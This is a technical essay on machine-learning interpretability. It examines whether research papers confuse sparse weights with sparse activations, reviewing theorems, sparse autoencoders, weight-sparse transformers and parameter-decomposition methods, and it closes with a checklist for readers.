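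These results concern a sparse pattern that changes with the input, unlike the theorems about diagonal networks, but the pattern is over tokens, whereas SAEs assume sparsity over features. When attention selects a single token, the output is close to that token's vector, whose entries can all be nonzero. Selecting a token can at most preserve the sparsity its vector already has. If each token's vector contains 20 features, the output contains about 20 when attention selects one token, but up to 200 when it averages ten.

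### Data built from a few features

Other theorems apply to data with the structure that SAEs assume, $x = \sum_j z_j m_j$ with few nonzero coefficients $z_j$. They concern whether training produces neurons aligned with the dictionary directions $m_j$.

A simplified calculation shows why sparse data can lead to such alignment. Suppose the directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Each $z_j$ is nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and has a random sign and variance 1. For a neuron whose incoming weight vector $w$ has length 1, let $c_j = w^\top m_j$ be its overlap with feature $j$. The sum before the ReLU is $\sum_j c_j z_j$. It has mean 0 and variance 1 for every $w$, but its average fourth power is

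$$3 + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 3\right)\sum_j c_j^4.$$

With 100 features and $p = 0.03$, this average is 33.3 for a neuron aligned with one feature and 3.3 for a neuron that overlaps equally with all of them. A training objective that rewards occasional large responses will therefore favor alignment. If the $z_j$ are Gaussian instead, the average is 3 in every direction, so nothing in the data favors one direction over another.

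Alignment can also reinforce itself. The derivative of $c_j^4$ is $4c_j^3$, so in gradient ascent on this quantity, an overlap of 0.2 initially grows eight times as fast as one of 0.1. The factors of a depth-4 diagonal network grow by the same rule. The neuron's incoming weights become sparse in the coordinates defined by the dictionary.

In this case the weights and activations are both sparse, but the activations are sparse because of the data. A ReLU neuron aligned with one feature fires only when that feature has a positive coefficient, which happens on 1.5% of inputs in the example. With the same weights but Gaussian coefficients, it would fire on half the inputs.

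In 2021, Zixin Wen and Yuanzhi Li proved a more realistic version for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same input. For data that combine sparse features with dense noise, they showed that neurons in a ReLU network learn the sparse features if the alterations make the noise in the two versions unrelated. Without such alterations, the representations mostly reflect the noise. The training task must therefore favor sparse features over other patterns, since their presence in the data is not enough.

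Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier used a similar model of data to study adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. In their analysis, ordinary training gives a neuron one main feature and small amounts of many others. Training on adversarial examples removes much of this dense mixture. So even with sparse data, a neuron's incoming weights may be only approximately sparse in the dictionary's coordinates.

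Recovery theorems for SAEs make similar assumptions. They assume activations with a known sparse structure and address whether an SAE finds the right directions. Dorrell describes two recent examples. Cui and colleagues (2026) show recovery when the features are extremely sparse and the inner products between their directions are zero or negative. Tang and colleagues (2025) analyze an approximate loss that is valid for sufficiently sparse features and show that only the true features minimize it.

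The condition on inner products limits the number of features, because a space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ directions whose pairwise inner products are all zero or negative. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can therefore have at most 8,192 features, far fewer than the 262,144 latents in the largest SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained.

Both theorems are about what an SAE can recover if a language model's activations have the assumed structure. They don't test whether activations have that structure, and neither do the theorems about sparse training data. Text has a sparse structure at the level of tokens, but this doesn't imply that a deep layer represents only a few features at a time.

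Dorrell derives conditions that the features in any optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming that the data are sparse. Two independent sparse features meet these conditions whatever the angle between their directions, but two features that are never inactive at the same time fail them if their directions are too similar. The SAE then learns mixtures of the two. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions on their training data but increasingly fail them on less similar datasets, so the features an SAE finds depend partly on its training text.

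## Whether networks with sparse weights have sparse activations

Imposing one kind of sparsity on a network and measuring the other is a more direct way to relate the two. Sparse weights can slow the spread of activity from layer to layer, but they don't make dense activity sparse. Researchers at OpenAI have trained language models with very sparse weights, but these models are weak evidence about whether sparse weights lead to sparse activations, because their design also limits how many activations are nonzero. Other methods start from ordinary networks with dense weights and look for sparse connections between features, or test whether each input uses only a small part of the weights.

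### How activity spreads through sparse weights

Suppose a ReLU neuron has $k$ nonzero incoming weights and no bias, and each unit in the layer below is active with probability $q$, independently of the others. The neuron can fire only if at least one of the $k$ units connected to it is active, which happens with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. If positive and negative sums are equally likely, the neuron fires half as often as that:

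| Share of units active in the layer below | Neuron with 4 nonzero weights fires | Neuron with 100 nonzero weights fires |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 34% | 50% |
| 3% | 6% | 48% |

A neuron fires half the time when every unit in the layer below is active, no matter how few weights it has. When activity in the layer below is already sparse, a neuron with four weights preserves much of that sparsity, while a neuron with 100 weights preserves almost none. Even with four weights per neuron, activity grows from layer to layer, rising from 3% to about 36% after five layers. A network therefore needs something besides sparse weights, such as negative biases, to keep activity low.

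### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each step of AdamW, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. The matrices started dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The sparsity comes from this explicit rule, so it is not an example of implicit bias.

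The purpose was to make circuits easier to find. A circuit is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep by minimizing a combination of the task error and the number of nodes. They fixed every deleted node at its average activation over the training data.

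At the same training loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. One circuit uses 12 nodes and nine edges to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. Deleting a circuit's nodes badly damaged the full model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

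If the total number of weights stays the same, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The main drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle dense blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

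### The limit on activations

These models have sparse activations by design. At every node location, the AbsTopK activation function keeps the quarter of the values that are largest in absolute size and sets the rest to zero. At most 25% of these values are nonzero whatever the weights are, so this sparsity isn't evidence of how sparse weights affect activations.

The residual stream has no such limit, because AbsTopK applies only to what the layers read from it and write to it. Its entries are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured its sparsity by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when most values are close to the mean and a few are far from it. Kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser, which the researchers regard as some evidence that activation sparsity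 emerges naturally from weight sparsity.

The AbsTopK limit was generally the same in all these models, so it can't explain the trend by itself. But each layer adds to the residual stream a vector that AbsTopK has made sparse, and the trend might not appear if AbsTopK were removed. A high kurtosis, like a low average number of active neurons, doesn't show whether the same entries are large on every token or different entries are large on different tokens.

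Gao and colleagues also varied how many activations could be nonzero. Even in models with sparse weights, some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Sparse weights alone therefore didn't seem to make activations as sparse as was useful for finding small circuits. Weight sparsity allowed more activations to be nonzero before nodes became polysemantic.

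A circuit with very few connections can rely on nodes that are active on every input. In the string-closing circuit, the attention head's query channel has nearly the same value on every token. Replacing this channel with a constant throughout the training data raised the loss less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output did. Another circuit, which counts nested brackets, includes a head with constant keys.

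*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from nodes to single weights. It examines one of the OpenAI coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m as a dense control. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had a clear interpretation. The share was far larger than in dense models, where one weight can contribute to many circuits. This finding concerns what the weights do and does not show how often the nodes are active.

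To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. Each bridge maps dense activations to sparse ones with a linear map followed by AbsTopK, like the encoder of an SAE, so here too the method imposes the sparsity of the code.

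### Connections between sparse codes

Sparse codes don't guarantee sparse connections. Suppose two latents with values $s_1 > s_2 > 0$ are active at the input of a layer and two are active at its output, so both codes have an L0 of 2. Each output depends on one input if the outputs are $s_1$ and $s_2$, but on both inputs if they are $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured these connections in Pythia language models. They trained one TopK SAE on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output. They then computed the Jacobian, whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output latent $i$ with respect to input latent $j$. If the block were a single matrix $W$ and both latents were active, this entry would be the connection strength $e_i^\top W d_j$ from the first section.

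With 32 latents active on each side, at most $32^2 = 1{,}024$ entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero for one token. If each active output latent depended on a single input latent, only 32 entries, about 3%, would be nonzero. The method does not make the remaining entries exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted the entries that exceeded a small threshold such as 0.01.

Standard SAEs left the connections dense. To make them sparse, the researchers trained both SAEs together and added a penalty on the Jacobian:

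$$\mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the block's input and output, MSE is the mean squared error and $k = 32$. With a moderate $\lambda$, the number of large entries fell dramatically, while the reconstructions became only slightly worse and the latents remained about as interpretable. With a large $\lambda$, the reconstructions deteriorated, almost entirely in the SAE on the output side.

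Farnik and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks with newly randomized weights. The number of active latents was 32 in every case. The Jacobian was sparser for trained networks than for random ones, but only modestly so with standard SAEs. The penalty made it sparser in both, and much more so in the trained networks. Heap and colleagues had found that interpretability scores for standard SAEs barely distinguished trained models from random ones, so the Jacobian is a better indicator of structure that comes from training, which here is circuit sparsity.

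A derivative describes only small changes, so the researchers also subtracted 1 from input latents, whose median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the derivative predicted the change in the output latent almost exactly. The method applies to one feed-forward block at a time, and its first version doesn't handle the gated blocks used in most recent language models.

### Splitting dense weights into components

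A network can have dense weights and still need only a small part of them for each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for such parts by writing a network's weights $\theta$ as a sum of components, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$. They train the components so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on each input, and each is simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers.

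The toy model of superposition shows what this means. Take five features in two dimensions, with $\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. In a trained model, the columns of $W$ often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. With columns of length 1,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Nine of the ten weights are nonzero, and rotating the pentagon slightly would make all ten nonzero. Suppose every bias is $-0.31$ and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. The table compares the full model with one that keeps only the first column of $W$.

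| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All columns, before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | $-0.81$ | $-0.81$ | 0.31 |
| All columns, final output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column 1 only, before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column 1 only, final output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are identical, so this input needs only one column. Braun and colleagues therefore propose five rank-1 components, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere, which add up to $W$. Standard matrix factorizations such as the singular value decomposition can't find these five components because they split a matrix of rank 2 into at most two pieces.

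The researchers' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), came close to this answer. The columns it found pointed in almost the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones, but were only 89% as long, which resembles the shrinkage in SAEs. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, keeps the $k$ most important and trains them to reproduce the output. As in a TopK SAE, someone has to choose $k$ in advance.

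*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed this requirement. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. For each input, a small network predicts each piece's importance $g_c$, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and trains the pieces so that the output stays the same. A penalty pushes every $g_c$ toward 0, but a piece can have $g_c = 0$ only if the output changes little when that piece is removed, wholly or partly, together with any other unimportant pieces.

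On the pentagon model, SPD started with 20 pieces. Five matched the columns of $W$ almost exactly, with 99% of their length, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

### Components that every input uses

SPD doesn't always find pieces that are sparsely used. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a $2 \times 2$ identity matrix in the middle of the pentagon model. Almost every input needs the whole matrix, and SPD split it into two pieces, the fewest that can add up to it. An SAE-like method could keep dividing the same layer into narrower latents that fire less often, but SPD can't gain anything from further splitting because its pieces have to add up to the original weights.

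A second test used a network in which 50 neurons approximate 100 functions, $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 input features. SPD split the matrix of incoming weights into 100 pieces, each important for one feature. It split the matrix of outgoing weights into 50 pieces that were active together even when the input contained a single feature, so they form one component that the network always uses. APD had divided the outgoing weights into about 100 components, roughly one per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of $k$. If they are right, the sparse use of the outgoing weights that APD found was an artifact of the method.

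SPD has a similar but milder weakness. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, SPD also split the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per feature. However, the importance values then fell well below 1 and the reconstruction became poor, which are signs that the decomposition is wrong.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD decides how much of each unimportant piece to remove by searching for the combination that damages the output most, instead of choosing at random. This is a stricter test of whether the pieces are unnecessary. Of 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 remained in use after training. The model needed about 205 of them at each token position, which is 2.1% of the pieces in use, or 0.5% of all the pieces.

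*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes the relation to activations explicit. For an input $x$ to one weight matrix, the reconstructed output is

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c(x)\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c.$$

A piece reads the direction $v_c$ from the input and writes the direction $u_c$ to the output. This is the form that SAEs assume, with the directions $u_c$ as the dictionary and the numbers $g_c(x)\,(v_c^\top x)$ as the code. A different set of pieces is active for each input, so sparse use of weights is a kind of activation sparsity. It is possible even when the weight matrix has no zeros.

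The code is sparse because of $g_c$, not because the products $v_c^\top x$ are zero. In the pentagon model, the hidden vector for feature 1 is $(1, 0)$, and its product with the second column of $W$ is 0.31. The bias cancels this value before it reaches the output, so the piece is unimportant even though its activation is nonzero. An SAE has to represent whatever is in the activation vector, whereas a parameter decomposition can leave out what the rest of the network discards.

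Decomposing all the weights of a large model still takes a great deal of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey use less compute by looking only for the components that process chosen inputs, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask. One large additional component handles everything else.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubts that transformers are sparse enough for this approach, writing that things "don't seem very sparse in Transformers". The commenter would not be surprised, though, if small transformers had complete sparse explanations, because the reality they model can probably be explained in sparse terms. The data would then again be a source of the sparsity.

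### Can activations alone reveal a network's features?

One argument for studying weights is that activations alone don't determine which features a network uses. Suppose a network represents blue and red squares and circles as the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, where the first coordinate $c$ is the color ($+1$ for blue) and the second coordinate $s$ is the shape ($+1$ for square). The next layer might use color and shape separately, or it might have one neuron for each combination, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(c + s - 1)$, which fires only for blue squares.

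Both networks have the same activations, so a method that uses only activations must give the same result for both. An SAE with four latents could have one for each color and each shape, with two active per input, or one for each combination, with one active per input. The sparsity penalty favors the combinations, which suit the second network but not the first. Adjusting the penalty cannot make the result right for both.

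Activations can also contain patterns that the network never uses. For example, a pair of input numbers might always lie on a complicated curve, even though the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. An SAE could find latents for short segments of the curve, which would describe the data correctly but not the network's computation.

Braun and colleagues propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism in the weights. By this definition, the first network above has features for color and shape, and the second has features for their combinations. They also see no reason to expect sparse latents to have sparse connections, and the dense Jacobians of standard SAEs support this.

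Weights don't have a meaning apart from the inputs they act on. Even if we know exactly how a classifier separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights could be harmless with one set of inputs and dangerous with another.

Parameter decomposition depends on inputs too, because it defines importance separately for each one. In the pentagon model, only one column matters when only one feature is present. If the weights stayed the same but all five features were present on every input, every column would contribute to the hidden vector each time, and we could no longer remove four of them without changing the output. So although the argument shows that activations are not enough to identify a network's features, weights are not enough either.

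Another option is to build a sparse code into the network, so that later computation has to use it. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) does this without restricting the number of nonzero weights. Before each feed-forward block, the model replaces the activation vector with a combination of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary. A formula generates these directions so that they are nearly at right angles to one another. The block receives only the features selected in this step, so we know which directions it uses.

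Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 20 billion tokens of training to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as it does for a dense model, far less than the 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse models. On several tests, including how well researchers could steer the model by changing a feature, their model did at least as well as a dense model with an SAE added after training. A model can therefore have sparse activations without sparse weights, at least when its architecture enforces the sparse activations.

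## How research papers pass from one kind of sparsity to the other

Some papers on training dynamics infer sparse activations from sparse weights without proving that one follows from the other. The clearest examples are an abstract, a row in a table and an explicit conjecture. Papers on SAEs tend instead to support their premise with experiments on trained networks and the toy model of superposition. The available texts therefore don't show that researchers routinely conflate the two kinds of sparsity, although researchers do use the same words for both.

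### Active neurons under mirror flow

Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study a family of training algorithms that generalizes gradient flow. They write in the abstract that different members of the family learn representations "ranging from sparse to dense neuron activations", but their theorem is about how many neurons the trained network uses at all.

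Mirror flow makes the speed of each weight depend on its size. With a potential called the hyperbolic entropy, a weight $\theta$ whose loss gradient is $g$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sqrt{\theta^2 + \lambda}\; g,$$

so larger weights move faster. The predictor of a diagonal linear network follows the same rule, up to a constant factor, with $\lambda = 4\alpha^4$. Here the rule applies to every weight of a nonlinear network. Another potential, with exponent $p = 3$, gives the rate $-g/(2|\theta| + \lambda)$, which slows large weights down.

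The theorem concerns classification, so it describes only the direction of the weights. With the hyperbolic entropy, the direction converges to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm of all the weights subject to $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$ for every training example.

Jacobs and Montúfar rewrite this problem for a two-layer ReLU network, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0, w_j^\top x)$. As before, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and divide its output weight by the same constant without changing the function or the neuron's strength, $s_j = |a_j|\,\|w_j\|_1$. For a given strength, the smallest value of $|a_j| + \|w_j\|_1$ is $2\sqrt{s_j}$, so the problem amounts to minimizing $\sum_j \sqrt{s_j}$.

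For a potential with exponent $p \ge 2$, the same argument gives $\sum_j s_j^{p/2}$, with the length of $w_j$ measured in the $\ell_p$ norm. Gradient flow is the case $p = 2$. The table shows how this sum changes when we replace one neuron of strength 1 with ten copies of strength 0.1, which together compute the same function.

| Algorithm | Quantity minimized | One neuron | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
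| Hyperbolic entropy | $\sum_j \sqrt{s_j}$ | 1 | 3.16 |
| Gradient flow | $\sum_j s_j$ | 1 | 1 |
| Potential with $p = 3$ | $\sum_j s_j^{3/2}$ | 1 | 0.32 |

The $\ell_2$ norm of the parameters does not favor one neuron over ten copies of it. The hyperbolic entropy favors the single neuron, while the potential with $p = 3$ favors the copies. So the choice of algorithm can change how many neurons a network uses.

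But those neurons may all fire on every input. Suppose the training inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both with the label $+1$. One neuron with incoming weights $(1, 1)$ and output weight 1 meets both constraints. Its strength is 2, so its penalty is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Two neurons that each respond to only one input, with incoming weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, have strength 1 each and a total penalty of 2. The single shared neuron has the lowest penalty of any solution. In a layer of 100 neurons, it would leave 99% of activations at zero, but the same 99 neurons would be inactive on both inputs.

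Even this count requires a threshold. The theorem implies that the unneeded neurons become weak relative to the others, but scaling down the weights of a ReLU neuron without a bias does not change which inputs activate it. If we count every nonzero activation, a network can therefore approach the limit without any neuron becoming inactive.

In the main experiments, Jacobs and Montúfar trained students with 100 neurons per hidden layer to imitate a teacher with three. For the two-layer student, they plotted each neuron's incoming weights, scaled by the size of its output weight. The hyperbolic entropy concentrated these weights on a few neurons aligned with the teacher's, while with $p = 3$ all the neurons stayed in use. For a three-layer student and an image classifier, VGG-16, they plotted the distribution of individual weights. When they removed the classifier's smallest weights, its accuracy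 fell less if it had been trained with the hyperbolic entropy. These plots are evidence of parameter sparsity. One caption refers to "active weights", where "active" can only mean "in use".

The phrase in the abstract is defensible on one reading, because a network that uses few neurons has few active neurons on any input. A reader who knows the phrase from work on ReLU transformers would instead expect neurons that each respond to different inputs. The wording is loose, but the paper doesn't wrongly infer that its neurons behave this way, and none of its 54 references is about sparse autoencoders.

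### From diagonal networks to ReLU features

Andriushchenko and colleagues are open about the step from weights to activations, and they use the word "conjecture" in the heading of the section where they argue for it. In the introduction, they define sparser features to mean that "only a few unique features are active for a given input".

Their experiments depart from this definition. One of their three general observations is that a longer period of high loss leads to sparser features, and they report it for every type of network they trained. The evidence was that the number of nonzero weights in the predictor fell in the diagonal network, which had 200 inputs and a target with 20 nonzero weights, while the share of distinct, nonzero activations fell in the ReLU networks. A reader who sees only the list of observations could think the same quantity was measured each time.

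The abstract also mentions both kinds of sparsity in consecutive sentences. The first attributes a bias toward sparse predictors to the training dynamics, and the second reports experiments that found sparse representations. The abstract doesn't use the word "conjecture", but it does describe the theory as a study of simple models supplemented by qualitative arguments.

Peng and colleagues use a table to compare the assumptions behind their own work with those behind four earlier explanations of activation sparsity. In one row, the assumed network is diagonal, with a depth of 2, and is trained by SGD for any number of steps. This description fits the paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

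The entry has some basis. A hidden unit in a diagonal network multiplies one input coordinate by one weight, so if that weight is zero, the unit outputs zero on every input. If training recovered the 20 correct weights and set the others to zero in both layers, 90% of the hidden activations would be zero, but they would come from the same 180 units every time. Peng and colleagues want to explain a different phenomenon, because nearly every neuron in T5 fires on some tokens.

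In the text accompanying the table, Peng and colleagues write that the result for general networks "remains conjectural", so they don't overstate what the earlier paper proved. But someone who cited only the table could easily present a theorem about weights and a conjecture about activations as an established explanation of activation sparsity.

### What interpretability research cites

The strongest evidence of confusion would be an SAE paper that cites a theorem about sparse predictors to support its premise. No clear example has surfaced. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the SAE literature is large and ruling such papers out would take a systematic survey.

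Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, provide a better test, because they discuss both literatures. Their paper argues that a mathematical theory of training is emerging and that it could help put interpretability on firmer foundations. They list four core assumptions of interpretability research:

- Features correspond to directions in activation space.
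- Features and circuits are located in particular parts of the network.
- Each feature or circuit is active, or matters to the output, on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler ones.

The paper calls its third assumption sparsity. It supports the assumption with three works, by Cunningham, Bricken and Hindupur and their respective colleagues, and cites no theorem about implicit bias. An earlier section does cite such theorems, from Woodworth and colleagues, Pesme and colleagues, and Even and colleagues, on the training of simplified networks. That section describes the general tendency as a preference for low rank, with the network learning some components of the task before others.

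Their definition of sparsity concerns the columns of the activation table, meaning how often each feature occurs. This is somewhat weaker than the premise of SAEs, because many rare features can still be active at once, but it is clearly about activations.

Simon and colleagues connect the two literatures in their list of open problems. They ask whether deep learning minimizes some measure of a function's complexity, and whether the sparse features and circuits of interpretability research emerge as the solution to that minimization problem. They also suggest that a theory of training could show when the four assumptions hold. They treat these questions as open, which suggests that no existing theorem implies the sparsity assumption.

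Theoretical papers on SAEs also borrow their assumptions from earlier work. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) assumes that representations are linear combinations of features. It cites empirical studies that found concepts represented as directions, and follows the work of Elhage and colleagues on superposition. The sparsity part of the premise may have less support than the linear part, because these studies bear more directly on whether features are directions than on how many are active at once. Any such weakness would come from limited evidence rather than from confusing sparse activations with sparse weights.

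Dorrell cites older mathematical work on dictionary learning, including results on when $\ell_1$ minimization can identify a dictionary and when sparse data determine one uniquely. Like the recovery theorems for SAEs, such results assume sparse codes, and they don't describe what gradient descent does to a network's activations.

### Texts that keep the two apart

*From Approximation to Emergence* covers both kinds of sparsity in separate chapters. The chapter on implicit regularization derives the $\ell_1$ bias of gradient flow for a linear regression problem in which each unknown is the square of a trainable number. It then covers classification and matrix factorization, and notes that neural networks in general need not minimize any simple norm. Twelve chapters later, the book covers sparse autoencoders, in which a penalty in the loss makes the codes sparse.

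Both chapters use the mathematics of sparse recovery, the first to find a sparse vector from few measurements and the second to find a sparse code when the dictionary directions overlap little. The book does not use either result as evidence for the other.

The SAE chapter uses the term "implicit bias" loosely when it describes sparsity as an implicit bias "in the explanation method", since the usual SAE penalty is explicit. But the phrase still attributes the preference for sparse codes to the SAE, not to the training of the network under study.

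Researchers trying to make models run faster have a practical reason to distinguish the two, because they can remove zero weights once, before anyone uses the model, but have to find the zero activations again for each input. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* points out that this rules out slow methods of storing the sparse activations, since skipping the zeros has to save more time than finding them takes.

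*Sparsing Law* (2024), which studies activation sparsity in language models, calls the sparsity produced by weight pruning "fundamentally different" from it. Pruning removes the same weights for every token, and the paper argues that removing many of them can therefore badly damage a model. Skipping only the neurons that contribute little to the current token may sacrifice less of the model's ability. The paper adds that engineers can combine the two methods.

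*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, which studies why activation sparsity arises in training, distinguishes sparse weights from sparse activations as clearly as work on efficiency does. It lists sparse weights, dead neurons, sparse attention and sparse activations as separate phenomena, and describes sparse weights as the most static of them.

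### Is "routinely conflated" fair?

The examples show that authors sometimes describe a result about weights in language that suggests a result about activations. They can't show how often this happens, because they come from papers that discuss both kinds of sparsity or use terms common to both. Estimating the frequency would require taking a random sample of papers and judging whether each one treats one kind of sparsity as evidence for the other.

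Jacobs and Montúfar, Andriushchenko and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all study training and extend its vocabulary or results to activations. None of the SAE papers above uses a theorem about weights. So even if the first habit turned out to be common, that wouldn't show that the premise of SAEs rests on a misreading of those theorems.

Gao's post on the differences between activation, circuit and weight sparsity is some evidence that people confuse them, since there is little reason to explain a distinction everyone already makes. It doesn't identify who confuses them or how often.

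Much of the apparent confusion may come from words that have more than one established meaning:

| Term | One use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature learning | Training that leaves few neurons or weights in use (Jacobs and Montúfar) | Training after which few distinct features are active on a given input (Andriushchenko and colleagues) |
| Active | Having a substantial weight in the trained network (Jacobs and Montúfar) | Having a nonzero activation on the current input (Peng and colleagues) |
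| Implicit bias | A preference of the training algorithm (Jacobs and Montúfar) | A preference of the tool that explains the network (*From Approximation to Emergence*) |

The vocabulary makes the two kinds of sparsity easy to confuse, and some papers on training are not clear enough about which one they have shown. But "routinely conflated" is too strong, because an author can use any of these terms correctly and still mislead a reader from the other field.

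### A check for readers

Four questions usually settle which kind of sparsity a paper is about. Are the zeros in the weights, activations, codes or connections? In which basis are they counted? Does the pattern of zeros change with the input? Does the paper prove that the zeros arise, measure them, or impose them through a penalty or an architectural limit? The answers can differ between sentences of the same abstract, so it helps to ask about each claim separately.

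One example is the abstract of *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, 2024), which concerns tasks where the correct output depends on only some of the input's coordinates. It mainly claims that SGD with small batches shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant coordinates to zero. Near the end, it also suggests that smaller batches make features more interpretable.

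| Question | SGD removes the irrelevant inputs | Smaller batches make features more interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| What has zeros? | First-layer weights | Not specified |
| In which basis? | The coordinates of the input | Not specified |
| For one input or all? | All | Not specified |
| Proved, measured or imposed? | Proved, with experiments | Suggested by the other results |

The main claim is about parameter sparsity that arises without a penalty, which Beneventano attributes to an effect of SGD proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Full-batch gradient descent needs an explicit penalty to find the relevant inputs in the first layer, so in that case the sparsity would be imposed.

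The claim about interpretability is reasonable if it means that we can see which inputs a neuron depends on. It doesn't imply that few neurons are active at a time, because a neuron with few nonzero weights can still be active on half of all examples.
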